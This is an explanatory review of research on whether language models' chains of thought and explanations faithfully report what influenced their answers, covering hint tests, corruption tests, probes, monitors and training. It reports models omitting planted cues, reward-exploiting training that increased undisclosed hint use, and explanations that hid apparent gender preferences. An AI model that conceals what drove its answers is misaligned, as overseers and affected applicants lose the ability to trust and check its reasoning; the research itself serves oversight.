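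The records have to be genuine. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that answers the auditor's queries with a compliant model while using a discriminatory one for the public. They also call this fairwashing, although it involves no substitute explanation. An auditor can't detect it from the company's answers alone and has to compare them with a second, independent source. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, because the method estimates how much honest answers from them should differ. Decision letters collected from applicants could serve as the second source.

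## Do language models name what influenced their answers?

A language model that turns down a loan can write its own reasons for the refusal, so the company using it doesn't need to pick a baseline or build a substitute model to explain the decision. Researchers can't determine the real causes of an answer by inspecting a network with billions of parameters, so they add a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it.

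### The hint test

Take a multiple-choice question: which of these planets has the shortest day, (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Mercury? A hint test goes like this:

1. Ask the question plainly. The model answers B, which is right.
2. Ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a well-known professor favours C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C. If the model still answers B, or moves to A, there is no sign that it followed the cue.
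4. Read the explanation. "Mars is small and solid, so it turns quickly" leaves the professor out, while "the professor is probably right" does not.
5. Repeat this with many questions and calculate

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{answers that moved to the cued option and came with a mention of the cue}}{\text{all answers that moved to the cued option}}$$

If a model switches to the cued option on 50 of 200 questions, and 20 of those 50 explanations mention the cue, the rate is 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, because an explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect. The cue normally points to a wrong answer, so the switch is unlikely to come from better reasoning.

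The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues planted biases such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

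Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young's report of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

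Chen and colleagues also studied training that rewards the use of a hint. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. In Young's account, such training increased the models' use of hints, but they disclosed it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Ordinary training on correct outcomes made the models acknowledge hints slightly more often, but the improvement then levelled off. Both results make sense if the reward depends only on the final answer, because such a reward doesn't favour an honest chain over a misleading one. The low disclosure rate shows only that training didn't teach the models to disclose their use of hints. It doesn't show that training taught them to conceal it, so it doesn't establish Young's inference that outcome-based training actively separates behaviour from stated reasoning.

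### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran a much larger version of the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from nine families and had 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each answered 498 exam-style questions once plainly and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The language model Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

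A model's size explained almost none of this variation. QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters. In the two families where Young compared an older model with a newer one, the newer one scored higher, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

Young also searched for telltale words such as "professor" in the chain of thought and in the final answer, which is the part users normally read. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence internally and "systematically suppress" it in their outputs.

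The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of what came before it, including innocent steps. To show suppression, a study would have to find that models leave hints out of the final answer more often than other considerations that mattered equally. Keyword matching can't show this, and Young describes the rates as approximate. Even so, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most mentions of the hints.

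*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a different experiment, which tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. However, the 20.7% isn't comparable with the rates above, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. Also, a model answering the follow-up question still has the original question in its context, so it can find the hint by rereading, whether or not the hint affected its first answer.

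Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised acknowledgement to 100%, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and they appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because Mehta detected acknowledgements by matching words from a list that included "hint". If he used the same list here, a reply of "I see no hints" would have counted as reporting one.

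### The same chains, scored three ways

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three causes for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the version of the model he reached through an online service may have been newer, and his judge may have accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. Nobody has separated their effects, so the two figures can't show that the model became more candid.

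Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, isolated the effect of scoring by classifying the same 10,276 chains in three ways. A list of 38 word patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. A two-stage method, which accepted every pattern match and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6%. The Sonnet judge, with its 69.7%, had instructions to accept a chain only if the hint served as a reason for the answer. The gap between the last two methods depended heavily on the kind of hint:

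| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Two-stage method | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A hidden data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

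In 883 of the professor cases, the two-stage method found an acknowledgement and the Sonnet judge did not. The reverse happened in two cases. The methods probably disagree over chains of thought that mention the professor but present the physics as the reason for the answer, such as "the professor thinks C; Mars is small and solid, so it turns quickly; the answer is C".

This undermines one of the main findings of *Lie to Me*, where Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking, perhaps because deferring to others conflicts with how developers train them to reason. The professor hint is near the bottom by the Sonnet judge's scores, but by the two-stage scores it is the hint that models acknowledge most. The rankings of models also change with the method. OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model scores higher than its 7-billion-parameter one with the Sonnet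 judge (81.0% against 56.9%) but lower with the two-stage method (71.9% against 80.2%). *Lie to Me* states that relative rankings stay stable across the classifiers, but Young's companion paper ranks Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

The better method depends on what an overseer needs to know. A mention is enough for an overseer who only wants to know that somebody tried to influence the model, but one who needs to know why the answer changed needs the stricter standard. Young checked the classifiers against each other, not against cases that people had labelled, so their error rates are unknown.

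Another problem with the earlier-conversation hint is that it rarely worked, changing the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs (11%). Language models sometimes change an answer after a trivial change to the prompt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues noted about deleting a comma. If adding any sentence would have switched the model to the hinted option in 2% of runs, about 120 of the 650 switches would be accidental, and a faithful chain of thought would not need to mention the hint in those cases. For the stolen answer key, 120 accidental switches would be under 4% of the cases. Part of the low score for the earlier-conversation hint may therefore be noise, which an experimenter could measure by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint.

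Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, a difference that a single percentage for the model would hide.

### When leaving something out is not saying something false

Suppose the chain about Mars never mentions the professor, but the model does work through the physics and rely on it. The chain is then incomplete, but less obviously unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava made this argument in December 2025, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They point out that a network's computation runs along many paths at once, and any account in sentences has to compress it. A hint test treats one particular omission as proof that the whole account is unfaithful.

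They first ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought left the hint out at least 80% of the time. They then replaced those same chains with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% for one small Llama model, so the models could not have been ignoring the chains in those cases.

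They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the chain. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, $x$ the plain question and $x_h$ the hinted one, with $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that each of them produced. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

averaged over many questions. In the planet example, say the model gives C a probability of 5% after the plain question and its own plain chain. Adding the professor while keeping the plain chain might raise it to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. Removing the professor and pasting in the chain about small, solid Mars might raise it to 60%, an indirect effect of 55 points. In the actual experiments with a professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned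 the professor. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. With a hint that stated the answer in a data tag, the direct effect generally dominated.

These results show that chains which omit the hint can still help produce the answer, but not that such chains are safe to rely on. In the planet example, the argument about Mars affects the answer, but the model only made that argument because of the professor, which a reader wouldn't guess. The chain meets one of Barez and colleagues' conditions for full faithfulness, causal relevance, but fails another, completeness.

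Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. For one model with the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at $k=16$. They take the rise as a sign that the model had been using the hint all along and lacked the space to say so. But the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts whatever the cause. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would also reach 89% in 16 attempts. They reply that chance mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the results for two of their hints stayed almost flat. But pure chance would also produce an almost flat result for a hint that the model mentions in one chain in a thousand. Even if their interpretation is right, it doesn't help a refused applicant,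 who gets only one explanation.

The judge they used to spot mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36% of the chains it flagged mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of the chains that did. The two errors happen to roughly cancel in the total, since 100 flagged chains would imply about 116 real mentions, but the judge is unreliable on any single chain. They repeated the tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, which largely resolves this concern for the three-dots experiment.

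If they are right, and on the main point they seem to be, a failed hint test shows that the model left out an influence known to be present, but not whether the reasons it did give were real. The omission alone is a problem for an auditor checking whether an applicant's postcode affected a decision, because the model could leave that out too.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The three-dots experiment is one of several tests that use no hint. Researchers instead change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters. In one, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there,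 and compared the new answer with the original.

They summarised each test with a score that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the text. These are four of their eight sets of questions:

| Questions | Score when cutting | Score when adding a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
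| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out a chain of thought changed the model's final answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems. It changed fewer than 10% of answers on the easy science questions, so those answers were in effect settled before the model began to write. On the logic questions, it changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

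Lanham and colleagues also tested two other explanations for why the chain helps. Replacing the chain with a row of dots of similar length gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing steps alone weren't what helped. Rewording the chain left performance about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. Both findings come from a 2023 model, and later models with far more training in reasoning could behave differently.

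If the answer stays the same after these alterations, that doesn't prove the chain was false. A person who knows at a glance that 15% of 200 is 30 can still write out the steps correctly. Lanham and colleagues accept this, and claim only that reasoning which doesn't affect the answer gives no strong reason for trust. When an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the mistake or may have corrected it.

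They reported too that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. For this they used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with a chain and without one. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three other families of models. They found a similar rise in capable models, though it set in at different sizes. They also noticed that weak models often repeat an answer for a trivial reason: they favour a particular letter. To correct for that, they divided by how often a model picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

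$$U_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled}}$$

The corrected score tracked accuracy closely ($R^2=0.74$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the score may just be a measure of accuracy.

Their correction is probably responsible for some of that relationship, which almost vanished without it ($R^2=0.025$). Suppose one model always picks A, another always knows the right answer, and neither uses its chain. Both give the same answers with and without the chain, so the top of the fraction is 1 for both. Shuffling the four options never changes the first model's letter, so the bottom is also 1 and the score is 1. The second model's letter stays the same only when the right answer stays in place, about a quarter of the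 time, so its score is about 4. The more accurate model gets a higher unfaithfulness score even though neither model relies on its chain.

The objection is still reasonable because a model that can answer a question without a chain of thought will tend to give the same answer with one, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy for it. Comparing a small model with a large one on the same questions therefore confuses differences in faithfulness with differences in ability.

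A newer measure seems to avoid the problem. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which earlier steps in a chain each later step logically needs, then estimate which steps the model's predictions depend on. If the final answer follows from step three alone but the model's prediction of it relies heavily on step one, the excess reliance counts as unfaithful. Scores on this measure were only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. The measure covers only reliance on earlier steps, with the question held fixed, so it would miss a hint in the question that affects the answer without passing through the chain.

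### What the network's internal state reveals

For open-weight models, researchers can also look at the numbers inside the network as it works. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), whose probes predicted a model's use of planted hints before it had written any reasoning. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

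This suggests that the network often contains information about the hint's effect from the start, and that the chain of thought leaves some of it out. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Training a probe also requires examples in which someone already knows about the hint, so it can't be expected to reveal an influence that nobody has thought of.

Zaman and Srivastava used a coarser method, converting the state of the network's middle layers at each point into the words it most resembled. Words from the hint appeared in the results even though the written chain of thought contained none of them. They often appeared near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. This fits the researchers' claim that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it. The indirect effects they measured are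 better evidence, because they measured them by changing the text and observing the answer.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the two approaches. It corrupts steps at different positions and reads the network's internal states to find where in the chain a step most influences the answer. Faithfulness appears to decline over long chains, as the title indicates and as Young also reports. The experiments used only chains that ended in a correct answer. This separates unfaithfulness from failure at the task but leaves out the wrong decisions that people are most likely to contest.

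### Cues in emails and search results

Real prompts seldom contain a note giving a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined chains of thought from prompts without planted hints. According to Young, they found that these chains were often unfaithful too. Unfaithfulness is harder to show in such cases because, without a planted hint, the experimenter doesn't know what the chain should mention.

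In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) kept the planted cue but made it resemble ordinary use. In one of their scenarios, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue tells the model whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material that implies them, such as emails or a browsing history. It arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, a program the model calls to fetch information. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, several released in 2026, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

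Their standard for disclosure is strict. The chain has to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, and a passing mention isn't enough. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue and $V$ is the share of those whose chains state the decision, the share of all answers that follow the cue without saying so is

$$H=F(1-V)$$

For example, if $F=0.5$ and $V=0.4$, then $H=0.30$. For an overseer, $H$ is more useful than $V$ alone, because a model that rarely follows cues has little to disclose.

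All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words stood in the user's message. The undisclosed share $H$ was higher for tools in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The models also stated the decision less often for raw material than for a summary. When Gema and colleagues adjusted for how clear the models themselves found each cue, they still stated the decision in their chains 13 to 14 points more often for summaries, so the fact that raw material is somewhat harder to interpret does not fully explain the difference.

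Some of the gap between tools and messages may reflect coincidence rather than hidden influence. Each scenario has two sides, and the experimenters cued both equally often, so an answer can match the cue by chance. They excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose that cues in messages sway 30% of answers and cues from tools sway 10%, that the model discloses all of this influence in its chain, and that 40% of the remaining answers match the cue by chance. Then $H$ is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for messages and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for tools, a gap of 8 points with nothing concealed. This is a serious possibility because the share of answers that followed the cue was close to half, between 43% and 58% across the four conditions.

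The choice of judge matters less here than in Young's data. With a second judge from another developer, measured disclosure was higher in every model, but the main differences between conditions remained. Comparisons within one study, under one judge, are more reliable than any single percentage.

Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points, and sometimes widened it. Mehta had found a similarly small effect, with acknowledgement rising from 20.7% to 21.8%. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, including all three Qwen models, the main reason was that undisclosed influence from users' messages increased.

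Gema and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect influence that the chain of thought left unstated. GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and scored how far each answer had been fitted to the user's preference. Given one transcript where the answer followed the cue and one from the comparison group, it scored the first higher about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did nearly as well from the context and answer alone. Adding the chain of thought improved the result by one to two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the chain in all four conditions.

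## What a language model's explanation lets an observer predict

The chain of thought behind an answer gave the monitor that Gema and colleagues tested little information about that answer. An explanation could still be useful if it helps someone predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason. If that is the real reason, a reader should be able to predict that the model would approve a similar applicant with a much higher income, and that a different job title would not change the decision.

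*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether an observer who has read it can better anticipate the model's answers to similar questions. Hint tests work only while planted cues can sway a model, and Mayne and colleagues expect such cues to stop working as models improve. Predicting answers to ordinary questions should remain a useful test however capable models become.

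### Measuring the gain

The test takes five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters pick a second question that differs slightly from the first.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer to it and the second question. It predicts how the first model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor tries again, this time with the explanation as well.
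5. The first model answers the second question, which settles whether the predictions were right.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer instead predicts the answer to the question that the explanation is about, which is easy if the explanation repeats the answer.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest improvement possible:

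$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, so there are about 27% fewer wrong predictions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The result depends heavily on the second question. In an example Mayne and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

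To keep the questions realistic and the cases similar, the researchers used pairs of actual records that differed in at most two features. This avoids the descriptions of impossible people that LIME and SHAP can create. The records came from six public datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes and a bank's marketing. A seventh dataset contained computer-generated dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one group of people or another. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, and every question had two possible answers.

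### Eighteen models and five predictors

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictor models. The explanations improved prediction for all 18, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. These are six of them:

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
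|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

In the Qwen 3 family, the gain rose with each increase in model size. The commercial models showed no such trend, and a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score. Longer reasoning helped slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more useful for prediction than the chain of thought, even though the chains were more than five times as long.

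The average gain varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on the diabetes questions and only 6% on the traffic dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30%). In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, the two models Mayne and colleagues tried had gains of 9% and 3%. They caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to show why the gains varied. But the gains were low on the subjects that would matter most to an overseer worried about prejudice.

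Explanations tended to help more when the model's stated confidence in its answer was high. They raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in those cases and by 4.5 points when stated confidence was low, which was rare. The high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct than the low-confidence ones.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Such explanations made up 5.8% of the total for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. "Misleading" may be too strong for some of them, since the count doesn't exclude cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too.

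In one clear case from the traffic dilemmas, a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

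A reader who applied the principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Both choices fit a rule of sparing the women, which the explanation never mentioned. However, each model answered each question only once, and a model with no preference could have switched by chance. Asking both versions many times would show whether gender was the cause.

To find out which features models explain badly, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk:

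$$\text{relative risk}=\frac{\text{rate of misleading explanations when the feature differs between the two records}}{\text{rate when the feature is the same}}$$

If 12% of explanations mislead when education differs and 7.5% mislead when it doesn't, the relative risk is 1.6. In the income questions, the relative risk was roughly 1.6 for education, about 1.3 for occupation, and close to 1 for sex, race and age. In the breast cancer questions, it was highest, at 1.83, for whether the patient had received radiation therapy. It was close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most.

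Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had difficulty putting task-related reasoning into words and were not hiding social bias. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but a relative risk of 1 for race doesn't show that models disclose their use of race. If race seldom changes an answer, leaving it out of the explanation will seldom mislead a predictor. Mayne and colleagues describe an income question on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status, though its prediction changed when those attributes did.

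### Better predictions without the true cause

An explanation can improve predictions without describing what drives the model's answers, although the standard assumes that it can't. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of questions, the model's answer stays the same 80 times and changes 20 times. Without an explanation, the predictor expects too many changes. It is right about 52 of the 80 and 15 of the 20, so its accuracy is 67%. With an explanation that contains only an assertion that the first case was clear, the predictor becomes more inclined to expect the same answer again. It is then right about 66 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. Its accuracy rises to 78%, a normalised gain of 0.33, even though the explanation contained nothing about causes and the predictor became worse at spotting changes.

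The real predictors did expect too many changes. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, that rate fell to 18.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 10.9 percentage points. If answers stayed the same in at least 63% of pairs, the drop in wrongly predicted changes is enough to account for the entire rise. Mayne and colleagues count this correction in the explanations' favour. It does help the predictor, but an explanation could produce it just by sounding reassuring, without giving a true account of how the model reached its answer.

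The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had less of this bias to correct and gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of 23% to 24% for the stronger pair and 33% to 36% for the rest.

Mayne and colleagues ran a good test of the reassurance theory. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations help only by reinforcing the answer, the replacement should work equally well. This experiment used the three best models in each family:

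| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did, by margins too consistent to be chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet gave several reasons, including low pay and an entry-level post. The models disagreed about a second employee record, which described someone with more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted the model's answer for this record after reading its own explanation, but were wrong after reading the other model's.

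Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is real but small, because another model's explanation supplied between 88% and 95% of the gain. An explanation can still be accurate when another model could have given it. Models that have learned from similar text probably weigh chest pain in similar ways, so one model's reasons may fit another fairly well. The remaining advantage could also arise without introspection. A model that is generally cautious may write cautious explanations, and a predictor could use that caution to anticipate its answers even if the model has no access to what produced the particular answer.

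Correlated features can also hide a false explanation. In the bank where ethnicity and district always match, a model that refuses people because of their ethnicity could cite their district instead. An observer could use this false explanation to predict the decision on every real applicant. Using real records keeps the questions sensible, but no real record at this bank could show that the explanation is false.

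A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The predictor may already have known what the explanation says, or the model may answer inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of inconsistency by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of at most 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

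### From yes/no questions to real conversations

A patient record in these tests lists about a dozen facts, and the explanation only has to identify the ones that mattered. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of an answer could be any phrase in a long prompt, and the answer could be a page of text. Mayne and colleagues leave free text as an open problem. They also found that the gain shrank as the second question differed more from the first.

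People might also use explanations differently than the predictor models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants predicted a model's answers before and after reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe the paper's findings as positive but note that it covered only one subject area.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied models in conditions closer to real use. Its automated system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly from records of real conversations. It picks out surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt and collects new responses to find out what the behaviour depends on. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(10, 2), which returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When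 CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict, even from a visible chain of thought. These cases are probably harder than Mayne and colleagues' questions, because CHIVE searches for surprising behaviour, whereas a prediction about heart disease usually has conventional reasons that any model can give. But an overseer is most likely to need an explanation when a model does something surprising.

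Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor access to three tools that read a network's internal state, but none made the effects of edits easier to predict than reading the conversation alone did. The tools often detected both the relevant phrase and the resulting behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, which describes internal states in ordinary language, a model judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

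### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Developers may be able to train models to disclose their reasons more reliably. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tried this with reinforcement learning. In one illustration, the experimenters ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy, but if the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave it out.

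Write $I=1$ if the insertion changed the answer and $M=1$ if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward during training is 1 when $I$ and $M$ agree and 0 when they don't. To evaluate the result, Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset:

$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\mathrm{Corr}(I,M)$$

Suppose an insertion changes 50 of 100 answers. The model mentions it in 40 of those 50 cases and in 10 of the other 50. The correlation is

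$$\frac{40\times40-10\times10}{\sqrt{50\times50\times50\times50}}=0.6$$

Unlike a hint test's acknowledgement rate, this measure penalises mentioning insertions that did not affect the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion would have a perfect acknowledgement rate but receive no credit on this measure.

The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters each and two kinds of insertion. One was a random word, usually an adverb or adjective. The other was an opinion that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Cheah and colleagues trained separate versions on each kind, then tested them on new questions from the two datasets used in training and on two unfamiliar datasets:

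| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, before and after training | Unfamiliar datasets, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Training clearly worked on familiar datasets. On unfamiliar ones, it worked for opinions, especially in Qwen, but hardly at all for random words. Cheah and colleagues describe generalisation across datasets as consistent, which doesn't fit the last two rows.

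A shortcut could explain the difference. The model writes its explanation after answering, and the teacher's opinion always favours a wrong option, so if the model's answer matches the teacher's, the teacher probably influenced it. The model could therefore earn most of its reward by mentioning the teacher whenever they agree, without using any information about how it reached the answer. This rule would work on any multiple-choice dataset, whereas no equally simple rule exists for a random adverb. Readers would still benefit from the disclosure, but the high scores for opinions would not be evidence that the model had learned to examine itself.

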